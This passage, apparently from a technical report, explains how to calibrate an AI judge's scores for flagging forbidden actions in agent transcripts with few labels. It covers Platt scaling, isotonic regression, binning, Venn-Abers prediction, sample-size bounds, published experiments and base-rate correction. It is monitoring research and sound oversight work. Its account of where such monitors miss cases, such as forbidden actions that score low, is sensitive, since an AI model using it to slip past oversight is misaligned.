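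The pair is much narrower than a confidence interval. If 20 positives and one negative among the 50 labelled transcripts score 0.9, and five positives and 24 negatives score 0.1, the pair for a new transcript at 0.1 is 5/30 and 6/30, or (0.17, 0.20). A standard 95% interval for five positives out of 29 runs from about 0.08 to 0.35. With n labelled cases on a step, the gap between the pair's two values is about 1/n, whereas sampling error shrinks only with the square root of n. The gap is useful for comparing parts of the scale and for spotting scores with almost no labelled cases.

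It also doesn't reveal a shift. For a new transcript at 0.9 the pair is (0.91, 0.95), which is narrow even though the actual probability in the traffic is 0.40. The proof requires the new case to come from the same population as the calibration set, and this calibration set is half positive by design.

### Coarse scores

Many judges score transcripts on a scale from 1 to 10, and often use only four or five of the values. Any calibration map, however flexible, assigns the same probability to transcripts with the same score, so it can produce at most ten distinct probabilities for such a judge.

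Isotonic regression handles tied scores naturally. Vovk and colleagues first average the labels at each distinct score and weight each average by its number of cases. Suppose two of four transcripts with a score of 7 are positive, and three of eight with a score of 8. The share of positives falls from 0.50 to 0.375 as the score rises, so the method pools the two groups and assigns both 5/12, or about 0.42. Equal-count bins need more care because several boundaries may fall on the same score. *CalArena* merges the duplicate boundaries, which leaves fewer bins.

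Applying Platt scaling to a judge's scores from 1 to 10 requires choosing how to space them. A score of 7 out of 10 isn't a probability of 0.7, and treating 10 out of 10 as a probability of 1 would give infinite log-odds. One option is to use the raw score as the input, as Platt did with his classifier's output. This assumes that each extra point multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^α. Another is to rescale the score to (s − 0.5)/10, which runs from 0.05 to 0.95, and take the log-odds. The step from 1 to 2 is then three times as large as the step from 5 to 6, which suits a judge that gives extreme scores only in clear cases.

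With 50 labels, the fit is unlikely to show which spacing is right. A sensible check is to fit both and compare the probabilities near the decision threshold. If they lead to different decisions, there are too few labels to choose between them, and the easiest remedy is to label more transcripts with the scores where the decisions differ. On a coarse scale, the logistic fit has a practical advantage over histogram binning with one bin per score. If no labelled transcript scored 3, the logistic fit still uses all the other labels to estimate a probability for that score, whereas histogram binning can only use the overall share of positives.

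## Mathematical results on how many labels are needed

Suppose 50 labelled transcripts all have the same score, and the true chance of a forbidden action at that score is 0.8. The natural estimate is the share of positives among the 50. Its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, so about 95% of the time it falls within 0.11 of the truth. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels.

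This calculation relies on a normal approximation and on knowing the true rate. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) starts from a guarantee that requires neither. With 150 labels, the observed share falls within 0.1 of the true rate at least 90% of the time, whatever that rate is. The normal approximation gives only 68 labels, even at a rate of 0.5, where it requires the most. Proven guarantees often require more labels than a typical problem needs because they must also hold for the worst cases.

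### Several bins

Histogram binning repeats this estimate in every bin. If B bins share n labels equally, each bin has n/B labels, and the error in each is √B times as large as with a single bin. With 50 labels and a true rate of 0.8, the 95% margin grows to about 0.25 for five bins and 0.35 for ten.

Gupta and Ramdas prove a bound that covers all the bins at once. With probability at least 1 − α, every bin's stated probability is within

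ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(n/B − 1)) )

of the true frequency in that bin, where n/B is rounded down. (The formula is for a version that leaves the cases that define the bin boundaries out of the averages. Ordinary histogram binning needs slightly more labels.) For ten bins, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, ordinary histogram binning takes about 2,900 labels. About 1,500 are enough for a weaker promise, that a random new case gets a probability within 0.1 of the truth nine times in ten. An earlier proof, for a version that set labels aside to choose the bin boundaries, required about 17,500 for that weaker promise. On a set of credit-default records, 500 labels were enough in practice.

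With 50 labels, the formula gives an ε of 0.28 for two bins and 0.51 for five, and a margin of 0.51 rules out very little.

### How the best number of bins grows

Using a single bin gives the smallest margin of error but discards the classifier's ranking of examples. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) measures both losses as excess Brier score over a perfect recalibration map. The calibration part is the squared gap between a bin's stated probability and the true frequency in that bin. The sharpness part is the squared gap between the true frequency in the bin and the true probability at each exact score. With B bins and n labels, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the paper bounds the calibration part by a multiple of B/n and the sharpness part by a multiple of 1/B².

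An example shows where the two terms come from. Suppose the true chance rises in a straight line from 0 for the lowest-ranked transcript to 1 for the highest, and each bin covers an equal share of the ranking. The average of q(1 − q) over the bins is then about 1/6, so estimating the shares from n/B labels each costs about B/(6n). Within a bin, the true chance spreads evenly over an interval of width 1/B, which has a variance of 1/(12B²). The total is about

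B/(6n) + 1/(12B²).

Setting the formula's derivative to zero gives 1/(6n) = 1/(6B³), so the best B is the cube root of n, which means three bins for 27 labels and ten for 1,000. With this B, the total is n^(−2/3)/4. The table shows the typical error, meaning the square root of the average squared error.

| Labels | 1 bin | 3 bins | 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
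| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With the best number of bins, the typical error falls only as the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many labels. The best number of bins also grows roughly as the cube root of n, but its exact value depends on the curve, with flatter curves needing fewer bins, and on the goal. Gupta and Ramdas suggest five bins for 1,000 labels because they want a 90% guarantee that the error is at most 0.12 in every bin, rather than the lowest average error.

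The 1/B² term requires the true chance to change gradually along the ranking. If it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at some score, the bin that contains the jump keeps a large error however narrow it is, and the sharpness part falls only as 1/B. Isotonic regression handles such jumps better because the data determine where its steps fall. Li and Yang (2026) prove in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* that its error is of order n^(−2/3) whenever the true chance never falls as the score rises, and that no method can improve on that order in the worst case. Their result is for continuous scores. A judge that uses only five scores can have one bin for each, which removes the sharpness part and leaves an average squared error of at most about 5/(4n).

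Li and Yang also point out that calibration alone takes few labels. If every case is given the overall share of positives among n labels as its probability, the expected squared calibration error is at most 1/(4n), or 0.005 for 50 labels. The additional labels are needed to keep high and low scores apart.

### Maps with one or two parameters

A formula with few parameters uses every label to estimate the same few numbers. If a logistic map with k parameters can match the true probabilities, standard large-sample theory says that fitting it to n labels gives an average squared error of at most about k/(4n). Platt scaling has two parameters, so its typical error (the square root of this) is at most about 0.10 with 50 labels and 0.02 with 1,000, compared with 0.14 and 0.05 for the best binned maps in the example above.

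If the assumed shape is wrong, some error remains however many labels are used. Suppose the best logistic curve typically misses the truth by 0.05. The squared error is then about 1/(2n) + 0.0025. With 50 labels, this raises the typical error only from 0.10 to 0.11. With 1,000 labels, the typical error is 0.055, slightly worse than with ten bins, and the two methods break even at around 700 labels. A worse-fitting formula would lose its advantage at a smaller number of labels, but with only 50, the shape would have to be badly wrong before bins became the better choice.

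Pooling labels across related questions can reduce the number needed for each. Li and Yang study one predictor used on m questions, such as one judge checking transcripts against m different rules, with n labels for each. If the true maps for the rules differ only by a constant, the error is at most of order (mn)^(−2/3) + 1/n, because all the labels help estimate the shared shape but only a rule's own labels help estimate its constant. With 300 rules and 16 labels each, these terms are about 0.0035 and 0.06, compared with 0.16 for a rule treated alone (all three ignore constant factors). The result assumes that the judge's scores have the same distribution under every rule, which may fail if some rules are violated much more often than others.

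The original version of scaling followed by binning, from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, splits the calibration set into three parts. It uses the first to fit the smooth map, the second to set bin boundaries so that the bins hold equal numbers of cases, and the third to average the map's values in each bin. To reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, it needs on the order of B + 1/ε² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, while histogram binning needs on the order of B/ε². For ten bins and an ε of 0.1, these expressions equal 110 and 1,000. The constant factors are unknown, so the figures show only how the requirements scale.

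The method needs fewer labels because it averages fitted values instead of labels. The labels in a bin are 0s and 1s, with a variance of up to 1/4, whereas the smooth map's values in the same bin usually lie close together, so a few cases give a stable average. The second and third parts don't need labels, so they can use unlabelled transcripts from the same population. However, the guarantee only limits the squared calibration error to twice that of the best map in the chosen family, plus ε², so it may be weak if no logistic curve fits.

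### What nobody can guarantee without assumptions

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, study calibration guarantees that hold for every possible population. Under such a guarantee, with probability at least 1 − α, a new case's stated probability is within ε of the true frequency among cases given that probability. They prove that no method that maps scores to probabilities one-to-one, such as Platt scaling, temperature scaling or beta calibration, can guarantee this with an ε that shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows.

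The proof compares two populations that look alike in any modest sample. In the first, every transcript has a 50% chance of being positive, whatever its score. The second consists of a billion transcripts drawn from the first, all with different scores and each with its label fixed, so the true chance of being positive at each of those scores is either 0 or 1. A sample of 50 transcripts from either population will almost certainly have 50 different scores and labels with no pattern.

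Suppose a method outputs an interval that contains the true chance with probability at least 1 − α in every population. In the second population the true chance is the label itself, so the interval must contain the label with that probability. Because samples from the two populations look alike, the same holds in the first population, where the interval must also contain 0.5 with probability at least 1 − α. It therefore contains both 0.5 and the label, which is 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − 2α, so its average width is at least 0.5 − α. For α = 0.1 this is 0.4, so the interval can't be tighter than plus or minus 0.2 on average, even with a million labels.

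Binning avoids the problem by putting many scores in one group whose frequency the labels can reveal. For a bin with N labels and an observed variance of V, Gupta and colleagues bound the error, in all B bins at once, by

√(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N.

If nearly all the labels in a bin agree, V is close to zero and the error bound falls like 1/N instead of 1/√N. With ten bins and α = 0.1, the bound is 0.017 for a bin with 1,000 labels and no positives.

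Gupta and colleagues recommend some form of binning as the last step of calibration for this reason. This advice seems too strong for small calibration sets. In the second population, the true chance jumps between 0 and 1 from one score to the next, which nobody would expect from a judge that ranks transcripts reasonably well. Assuming that the chance never falls as the score rises rules out such populations and restores Li and Yang's n^(−2/3) rate. The argument also doesn't apply to a judge with ten possible scores, because each score recurs and the frequency of positive labels at that score can be measured directly.

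### What Venn-Abers prediction guarantees

In Venn-Abers prediction, the output computed with the new case's true label is perfectly calibrated. Vovk and Petej (2012) prove this in *Venn-Abers Predictors* for any number of labels and any shape of curve. They also prove that any method with this property must contain a predictor of the same general type, provided that the method doesn't depend on the order of the labelled cases.

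The guarantee also holds for a simpler method that ignores the scores, which shows both why it holds and how weak it is. If k of n labelled cases are positive, this method outputs k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/(n + 1). The output that matches the new case's label (the first if negative, the second if positive) is the share of positives among all n + 1 cases. Each of those cases was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is positive equals that share. The proof for Venn-Abers prediction applies the same reasoning within each step of the isotonic fit.

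The pair can miss the true probability, although *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes it as an interval guaranteed to contain that probability. Take 50 random labels from a population that is half positive. The stripped-down pair contains the true rate of 0.5 only if exactly 25 of the labels are positive, which happens 11% of the time. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) more accurately calls the pair a range of values for a perfectly calibrated prediction. Vovk and Petej prove one consequence that involves no unknown label. Over repeated draws of the calibration set and the new case, the average lower output is at most the base rate, and the average upper output is at least the base rate.

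### Rare positives set the real sample size

The total number of labels is misleading when positives are rare. At a base rate of 1%, 200 randomly sampled labels contain two positives on average and none at all 13% of the time (0.99^200). At the 2% rate of the running example, 50 randomly sampled labels contain no positives 36% of the time, and a sample without positives gives no evidence about how positives score.

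For a rare behaviour, the relative error of an estimated rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of positives. With 25 positives it is 20%, whether they came from 1,250 labels or 12,500. The slope of a Platt fit depends on the counts in a similar way. When positives and negatives follow normal curves with the same variance v, the slope is the difference between their means divided by v. With N₊ positives and N₋ negatives, the estimated difference has a variance of

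v(1/N₊ + 1/N₋).

With one positive and 49 negatives, the difference between the two classes' mean scores has a standard error of 1.01 within-class standard deviations. With 25 of each, the standard error is 0.28, and with 25 positives and 1,225 negatives it is 0.20. At a 2% base rate, about 640 random labels give as much information about the slope as 50 labels chosen to be half positive. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* gives a bound for changed base rates that includes a related term, inversely proportional to the number of labels times the share of the rarer class.

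A team that oversamples positives has to shift the fitted log-odds to the base rate of the traffic, as a later section explains, and the 25-and-25 sample contains no information about that rate. How the team finds its positives also matters. If it read only high-scoring transcripts, it would miss the 40 forbidden actions that scored 0.1.

Even with a perfect correction, the sample may contain too few high-scoring negatives. In the running example, only 2.4% of negatives score 0.9, so a sample of 25 labelled negatives has a 54% chance of containing none with that score. Suppose 20 of the 25 positives score 0.9. Correcting the raw counts to a base rate of 2% then gives a probability at that score of 1 if no negatives in the sample score 0.9, 0.29 if one does, and 0.17 if two do. The true value is 0.40. Negatives are easy to find, though someone still has to read them, and a few hundred more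 would improve the estimate much more than a few more positives.

Choosing transcripts by score requires no base-rate correction, because it doesn't change the chance of a positive at a given score. Fifty random transcripts from the 400 that scored 0.9 would contain about 20 positives and would estimate that group's positive rate of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.07. The low-scoring group's rate remains difficult to estimate, because a random sample of 25 from its 9,600 transcripts has only a 10% chance of containing a positive.

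### Fitting a map and verifying it

Checking how well a fitted map is calibrated requires labels that were not used to fit it, and usually requires more labels than fitting does. Histogram binning and isotonic regression match the labels they were fitted on exactly, as *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, so their calibration error on those labels is zero regardless of their error elsewhere. More labels are usually needed because a check can't share information across scores the way fitting can. Platt scaling fits a formula, so a label at one score informs the probability at every other score. A check on whether that formula is right cannot rely on it, and has to measure frequencies separately along the scale.

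In the running example, checking that transcripts given a probability of 0.40 are positive 40% of the time, to within 5 percentage points, takes about 370 labels from that group. For the group given 0.004, ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 labels, all negative. At the true rate, a sample of 300 contains at least one positive 71% of the time, so even a correct map would usually need a larger sample to pass.

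*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* works out how this grows with the number of outputs. To estimate a squared calibration error E² to within half its value, the usual method of adding up squared gaps needs on the order of B/E² labels. The upward bias of binned estimates accumulates from bin to bin, and an estimator from meteorology subtracts its expected size. For a bin with stated probability s, observed share y and m labels, it uses

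(s − y)² − y(1 − y)/(m − 1).

In a bin of five cases whose true and stated probability is 0.5, the first and second terms both average 0.05, so their difference averages zero, as it should. With this correction, the number of labels needed falls to the order of √B/E². For ten outputs and a calibration error of 0.05, the earlier expression gives 4,000 labels and this one gives about 1,260. The corresponding figure for fitting by scaling and then binning is 410. All three figures leave out the constants.

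Maps with continuous outputs are even harder to verify. The first section gave an example in which measuring with two bins misses a large error. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that for any choice of bins and any continuous one-to-one map, there is a population on which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. In the paper's experiments, the calibration error of an image classifier after Platt scaling was about 0.02 when measured with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. Another measure, the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, is also hard to estimate. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) finds that the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs.

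Both tasks need more labels if the probabilities have to be calibrated separately within groups, such as coding, browsing and email tasks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that producing a predictor with a calibration error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels for one population or a fixed number of groups, and 1/ε³ if the number of groups grows as a power of 1/ε. For an ε of 0.1, these are 100 and 1,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that the number of labels needed to estimate a strict version of the group-wise error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct probabilities.

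Narrower checks need fewer labels. Comparing the average predicted probability with the share of positives in a fresh random sample tests one number, and refitting a slope and intercept on that sample tests two. These checks need about as many labels as fitting those numbers did. They can detect a wrong base rate or general overconfidence, but not a curve that is too high in one part of the scale and too low in another. When positives are rare, the precision of even these checks depends on how many positives the fresh sample contains.

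## Experiments on small calibration sets without shift

The bounds in the last section hold for worst cases or invented curves, so they can't show which map works best on real scores. Experiments can, at least when the calibration and test cases come from the same population, but few use 50 labels or fewer.

### The comparison from 2005

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared the probabilities from different learning methods and found that the errors had characteristic shapes. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, pushed probabilities away from 0 and 1, so plotting observed frequency against score gave an S-shaped curve. Naive Bayes, which treats every piece of evidence as independent, pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1. Neural networks and bagged trees had neither bias and were well calibrated without correction.

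They then tried Platt scaling and isotonic regression as corrections and measured how much data each needed. Platt scaling suits the S-shaped error because the logistic function has the same shape. Isotonic regression can also fit the naive Bayes error, which is steep at both ends and flat in the middle, unlike a logistic curve fitted to raw probabilities. After calibration, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities.

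Because of this flexibility, isotonic regression needs more labels. The usual rule of thumb is that it works very well with at least 1,000 calibration cases but may overfit with far fewer, where Platt scaling is safer. In the last section's example, ten bins caught up with Platt scaling at 700 labels. That is close to the rule's threshold partly by luck, because the crossing point depends on how badly the logistic curve fits. The rule also doesn't account for how few of the labels may be positive.

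### CalArena

*CalArena* is far larger, with nearly 2,000 experiments that each pair one dataset with one trained model. The two-class experiments comprise 832 with classical models on tabular data, 314 with newer models on tabular data, and 13 with image classifiers. In each experiment, Berta and colleagues fitted 19 calibration maps on one set of cases and compared them with the unchanged scores on another.

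They ranked the maps by how much each lowered the Brier score, which also penalises a map for erasing useful distinctions between scores. A method's win rate is the share of its competitors that it beats, averaged over experiments.

Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration, all logistic formulas with two or three parameters, had the best average win rates. How much they helped depended on the type of model. On classical tabular models, the best win rate was about 0.6, against about 0.5 for the unchanged scores. On newer tabular models, the best methods exceeded 0.7 and the unchanged scores fell below 0.5. On image classifiers, Platt scaling had a win rate above 0.8 and the unchanged scores had one below 0.2, so these classifiers were not well calibrated, unlike the neural networks of 2005.

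Win rates don't measure the size of the gains. On classical tabular models, even the best map lowered the Brier score by only 0.0036 on average, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.0039. On image classifiers, Platt scaling lowered it by 0.034, plus or minus 0.015. The table gives average reductions on the classical tabular models, multiplied by 100. A negative figure means the map made the score worse.

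| Map | Reduction in Brier score | Reduction in log loss | Reduction in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 1.22 | 0.97 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.28 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.67 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | −16.22 | 1.81 |
| Platt scaling on raw probabilities | 0.16 | 1.02 | 0.60 |
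| Histogram, equal-width bins | 0.08 | −10.41 | 2.13 |
| Scaling, then binning | −0.32 | 0.65 | 2.26 |
| Histogram, equal-count bins | −0.44 | −12.52 | 2.44 |

Histogram binning with equal-count bins had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. ECE measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies but not refinement, so it doesn't penalise a map for giving very different cases the same probability.

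The running example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the judge's scores varied slightly within each of its two groups, so that ten equal-count bins could divide the ranking at any point. The top bin would hold 1,000 transcripts: the 400 high-scoring ones and 600 from the lower group. About 16% of them contain a forbidden action, so all 1,000 would get a probability of 0.16, instead of 0.40 for the high-scoring transcripts and 0.004 for the others. The map would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its Brier score would be 0.0173 instead of 0.0136, and a team with a review threshold of 0.05 would read 600 more transcripts to find two or three more forbidden actions. Equal-count bins are therefore a poor choice for rare events, because the positives are concentrated in a small part of the ranking.

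The ECE estimate probably also favours binning. A map with ten outputs fills at most ten of the 15 bins that Berta and colleagues used, so the filled bins hold more test cases on average, and chance produces smaller gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

The log-loss column shows the harm from predicting probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Isotonic regression raised log loss by 0.16 on average, though the interval just includes zero. Venn-Abers prediction, which never outputs 0 or 1, lowered log loss by 0.016. *Beyond ECE* (2026) found a similar pattern on 15 datasets with boosted trees, using its own measure of the risk from confident errors. It classed 6 datasets as risky with the original scores, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling.

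Two more results support advice from earlier sections. On image classifiers, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.034 when its input was log-odds and by 0.011 when its input was raw probabilities. Penalties mattered even more for maps with many parameters. On image classifiers with several classes, matrix scaling, which lets every class's score affect every other class's probability, raised the Brier score by 0.10 on average, while structured matrix scaling, which penalises the same parameters, lowered it by 0.05.

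The evidence that smooth calibration maps outperform stepped ones is less consistent. Centred isotonic regression, which joins the steps with sloping lines, outperformed ordinary isotonic regression on tabular models, but on two-class image classifiers it lowered the Brier score by 0.026, compared with 0.030 for the ordinary version.

None of these results directly show what to do with 50 labels. Berta and colleagues don't break their results down by calibration-set size, but they published the size for every experiment, so someone else could. They also leave language models for future work.

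The last section's formula gives a rough idea of how the ranking might change. Fitting k parameters to n labels can raise the Brier score by up to about k/(4n), which is 0.01 for Platt scaling with 50 labels. That increase is almost three times the best average gain on classical tabular models, so with so few labels it could well be better to leave their scores uncalibrated. For image classifiers, the increase is less than a third of the gain. In the running example, a perfect map would lower the Brier score by 0.019, so a two-parameter map could still help, but a third parameter is hard to justify because it could add up to another 0.005.

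### Varying the number of labels

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the calibration set. They gave three sets of mathematics problems to five open language models, computed a score from the probabilities of the words in each answer, and fitted maps from that score to the chance that the answer was correct. Isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 labelled answers, but on two of the problem sets, GSM8K and SVAMP, it needed more before the gains were stable.

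A likely reason is that models give few wrong answers on easier problems. If a model gets 90% of its answers right, 50 labelled answers include only about five wrong ones. The result for 50 labels also rests mainly on ECE, which favours step-shaped maps, so it is weaker evidence for isotonic regression than it looks.

*Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared a two-parameter logistic curve with isotonic regression for correcting an automated judge's scores of art critiques. It measured the average error of the corrected scores on 155 held-out samples, so the experiment tests the shape of the correction, not the quality of probabilities. At the three smaller calibration set sizes, the ± values show the spread over 30 repeats.

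| Labels | Logistic curve | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.457 ± 0.014 | 0.461 ± 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.450 ± 0.009 | 0.445 ± 0.014 |
| 200 | 0.447 ± 0.004 | 0.443 ± 0.010 |
| 295 | 0.446 | 0.449 |

The two maps change order twice, and the gaps between them are small compared with the spread, so there is no clear size at which one overtakes the other. The logistic curve varied less at every size with repeats. The judge's uncorrected scores had an average error of 0.454, slightly lower than that of either map with 50 labels.

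Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, studied models that assign a class to every pixel of an image. They fitted five calibration maps using 5 to 99 street scenes or 3 to 50 brain scans. For the street scenes, the maps had from one parameter (temperature scaling) to 8,400 (a map with separate settings for each predicted class). Results were largely stable from about 25 images upward and varied most with the smallest calibration sets, where the more flexible maps could have higher log loss or calibration error.

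Kirscher and colleagues took their calibration and validation images from one fixed pool and used the validation images to choose the fitting settings. A larger calibration set therefore left fewer images for choosing those settings, which makes the comparison slightly harder to interpret. For the street scenes, the largest calibration set left only one validation image.

The finding that 25 images are enough doesn't mean that 25 labels are enough, because one street scene contains about two million labelled pixels. They aren't two million independent labels either, since neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. The same problem arises if people label agent transcripts step by step. For estimating an average, m labels from each of n transcripts are worth about

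nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent labels, where ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same transcript. With 50 transcripts of 40 steps each and a correlation of 0.2, the 2,000 labels are worth about 227. A team that treats them as 2,000 will choose too flexible a map and place too much trust in it.

### Borrowing from a better-calibrated model

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, correct a model without labels. They instead use a second model as a reference, which may be less accurate than the first but is assumed to be calibrated. The method also needs both models' outputs on the same unlabelled cases.

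In one example, a primary model gives half of the cases a 10% chance and the other half 70%, which averages 40%. The reference gives every case 50%. If the reference is calibrated, half of all cases are positive, so the primary model must be too low on average. The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, and the loss function determines what counts as smallest. For the Brier score, it adds 10 percentage points to both outputs, giving 20% and 80%. This lowers the expected Brier score by exactly 0.01, the square of the change, for any true frequencies in the two halves that average 50%.

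For log loss, the smallest change adds the same constant to every log-odds, which gives 18% and 82%. With a constant reference, the method is therefore the one-number shift from the section on calibration maps, with the reference's probability replacing the labelled share of positives. If the reference in the running example were always 2%, the result would equal that section's fit to all 10,000 labels. Without using any labels, the method would lower the Brier score from 0.0324 to 0.0137, which is almost the best possible.

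The result then depends on the reference's figure of 2%. If the reference gave 10% instead, the probabilities would be 0.86 and 0.07, and a team with a threshold of 0.05 would still review every transcript. Kong and colleagues extend their guarantee to imperfect references, but it ensures an improvement only if the gain from removing the contradiction exceeds a penalty for the reference's own calibration error.

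The method also can't correct an error that doesn't contradict the reference. Suppose the primary model predicts 10% and 90% for two equal-sized groups whose true frequencies are 30% and 70%, and the reference predicts 50% for both. The primary model is overconfident, but its average prediction matches the reference. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement exists only when no pattern of outcomes would make both models calibrated. A reference that varies from case to case imposes more constraints and can reveal more errors.

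Kong and colleagues used language models of about eight billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, as the primary models. The references were the same models before that training, which tend to be less accurate but better calibrated. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the method cut ECE by more than 40%. These results don't establish whether a judge model is calibrated about forbidden actions before instruction training. Checking that requires labels, and Kong and colleagues suggest using a small labelled set to compare the two models' calibration.

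### One-bit threshold answers

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) addresses hidden scores rather than scarce labels. Its method replaces the scores with threshold queries but still needs a label for every case. It suits a language model whose provider shows only a "yes" or "no" answer but lets users add a constant to the log-odds of one answer. Subtracting 2.20 from the log-odds of "yes" makes the model answer "yes" only if its hidden probability is at least 0.9, so one call shows whether the score reaches a chosen threshold.

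A random threshold t for each case is enough to estimate the Brier score. If a positive case scores below t, the method records a penalty of 2(1 − t), and otherwise zero. Averaged over thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the penalty for a score s is

∫ 2(1 − t) dt from s to 1 = (1 − s)²,

which is the ordinary Brier penalty. For a negative case, the penalty is 2t if the score is at or above t, and it averages s².

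Single answers are noisy, although their average is right. Plaud and colleagues show that the extra variance is at most 1/3 per case, which can add a standard error of up to 0.08 with 50 labels and 0.02 with 1,024. The judge's Brier score is only 0.03, so a team may need more labels when the scores are hidden.

Fitting a temperature works in a similar way, with a log-loss version of the penalty. Using 1,024 labelled questions and one call per question, Plaud and colleagues recovered over 98% of the improvement that temperature scaling achieves with visible scores. They tested four open language models on two question-answering benchmarks. Reconstructing the scores through repeated calls took five or six calls per question to match this result. The method is useful for teams without access to scores, but the experiments fitted a one-parameter map and used about 20 times as many labels as the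 running example.

### Choosing which cases to label

A team that can see the scores can use them to decide where its labels will help most. Getting the scores takes no extra work once the judge has read the transcripts, and, as the last section explained, selecting by score doesn't bias the frequency at each score.

In the running example, suppose the map simply gives each of the two score groups its labelled share of positives. Sampling error then adds

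w₁q₁(1 − q₁)/n₁ + w₂q₂(1 − q₂)/n₂

to the Brier score on average, where w is a group's share of the traffic, q its true frequency and n its number of labels. A typical random sample of 50 has two labels from the upper group and 48 from the lower one, which adds 0.0049. (There is also a 13% chance that it has none from the upper group.) Taking 25 from each adds 0.00054. By this measure, 50 labels split evenly by score are worth about 450 random ones. The best split, about 30 and 20, is barely better, so the team doesn't need to know the frequencies in advance.

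The gain is large because the invented judge ranks well and positives are rare. The gain also depends on how the probabilities are used. The 25 labels from the lower group will usually all be negative, and smoothing as in Platt scaling would then give that group a probability of 1/27, or 0.037. This is below the review threshold of 0.05, so the team would still make the right decisions. But it is nine times the true frequency, and because the group contains 9,600 transcripts, the average probability over the traffic would be about 5% instead of 2%.

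## Mathematical results on which shifts can be corrected

The experiments in the last section drew calibration and test cases from the same population. When the population changes, exact corrections exist for label shift and covariate shift, but each relies on an assumption that unlabelled data cannot confirm. Conditional shift cannot in general be corrected without new labels.

### Label shift and the odds

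By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with score s is positive are

P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s) = [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the source base rate. Label shift leaves the first bracket unchanged and alters only the second. If the target base rate is π′, then

target odds = source odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose a map fitted on the half-positive calibration set gives a transcript a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9. The base-rate odds are 1 in the source and 0.02/0.98 = 1/49 in the target, so the corrected odds are 9/49, or 0.184, and the corrected probability is about 0.16. The correction subtracts ln 49 = 3.89 from every case's log-odds.

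The correction needs calibrated source probabilities. A perfect map for a half-positive population turns the judge's two scores into 0.97 and 0.17, and correcting these gives 0.40 and 0.004, the true frequencies in the traffic. But the correction magnifies small errors near the top of the scale. It turns source probabilities of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99 into 0.16, 0.40 and 0.67, so an error of two percentage points in the source map, which is far too small to detect with 50 labels, can become an error of 27 points in the target.

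Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, credits the formula to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) and notes that a special case for logistic regression dates from 1979 or earlier. Tasche is interested in banks, which often have to adjust estimated default probabilities to a new overall default rate. The new rate alone doesn't determine the adjustment, because many maps produce the right average. For instance, multiplying 0.97 and 0.17 by 0.099 gives 0.096 and 0.017, which also average 2% over the 10,000 transcripts. Singling out 0.40 and 0.004 requires the label shift assumption.

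Unlabelled scores are sometimes enough to rule out label shift. Under label shift, the distribution of target scores must be a mixture of the source's distributions for positives and negatives. The judge gives 0.9 to 80% of positives and 2.4% of negatives, so at any base rate, between 2.4% and 80% of the target should score 0.9. If only 1% of some new traffic did, label shift could not be the explanation. Tasche points out that label shift also leaves AUROC unchanged, so if labelled target data give a different AUROC, that rules it out too.

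### Estimating the new base rate without labels

If nobody knows the target base rate, the label shift assumption also makes it possible to estimate it from unlabelled scores. The older method inverts the confusion matrix, the table of a classifier's correct and incorrect verdicts. Let t be the share of positives that score 0.9, f the share of negatives that do, and r the share of all target cases that do. Then r = π′t + (1 − π′)f, and solving for the base rate gives

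π′ = (r − f) / (t − f).

In the running example this is (0.04 − 0.0245) / (0.8 − 0.0245) = 0.02. (A later section uses the same formula to correct reported rates.)

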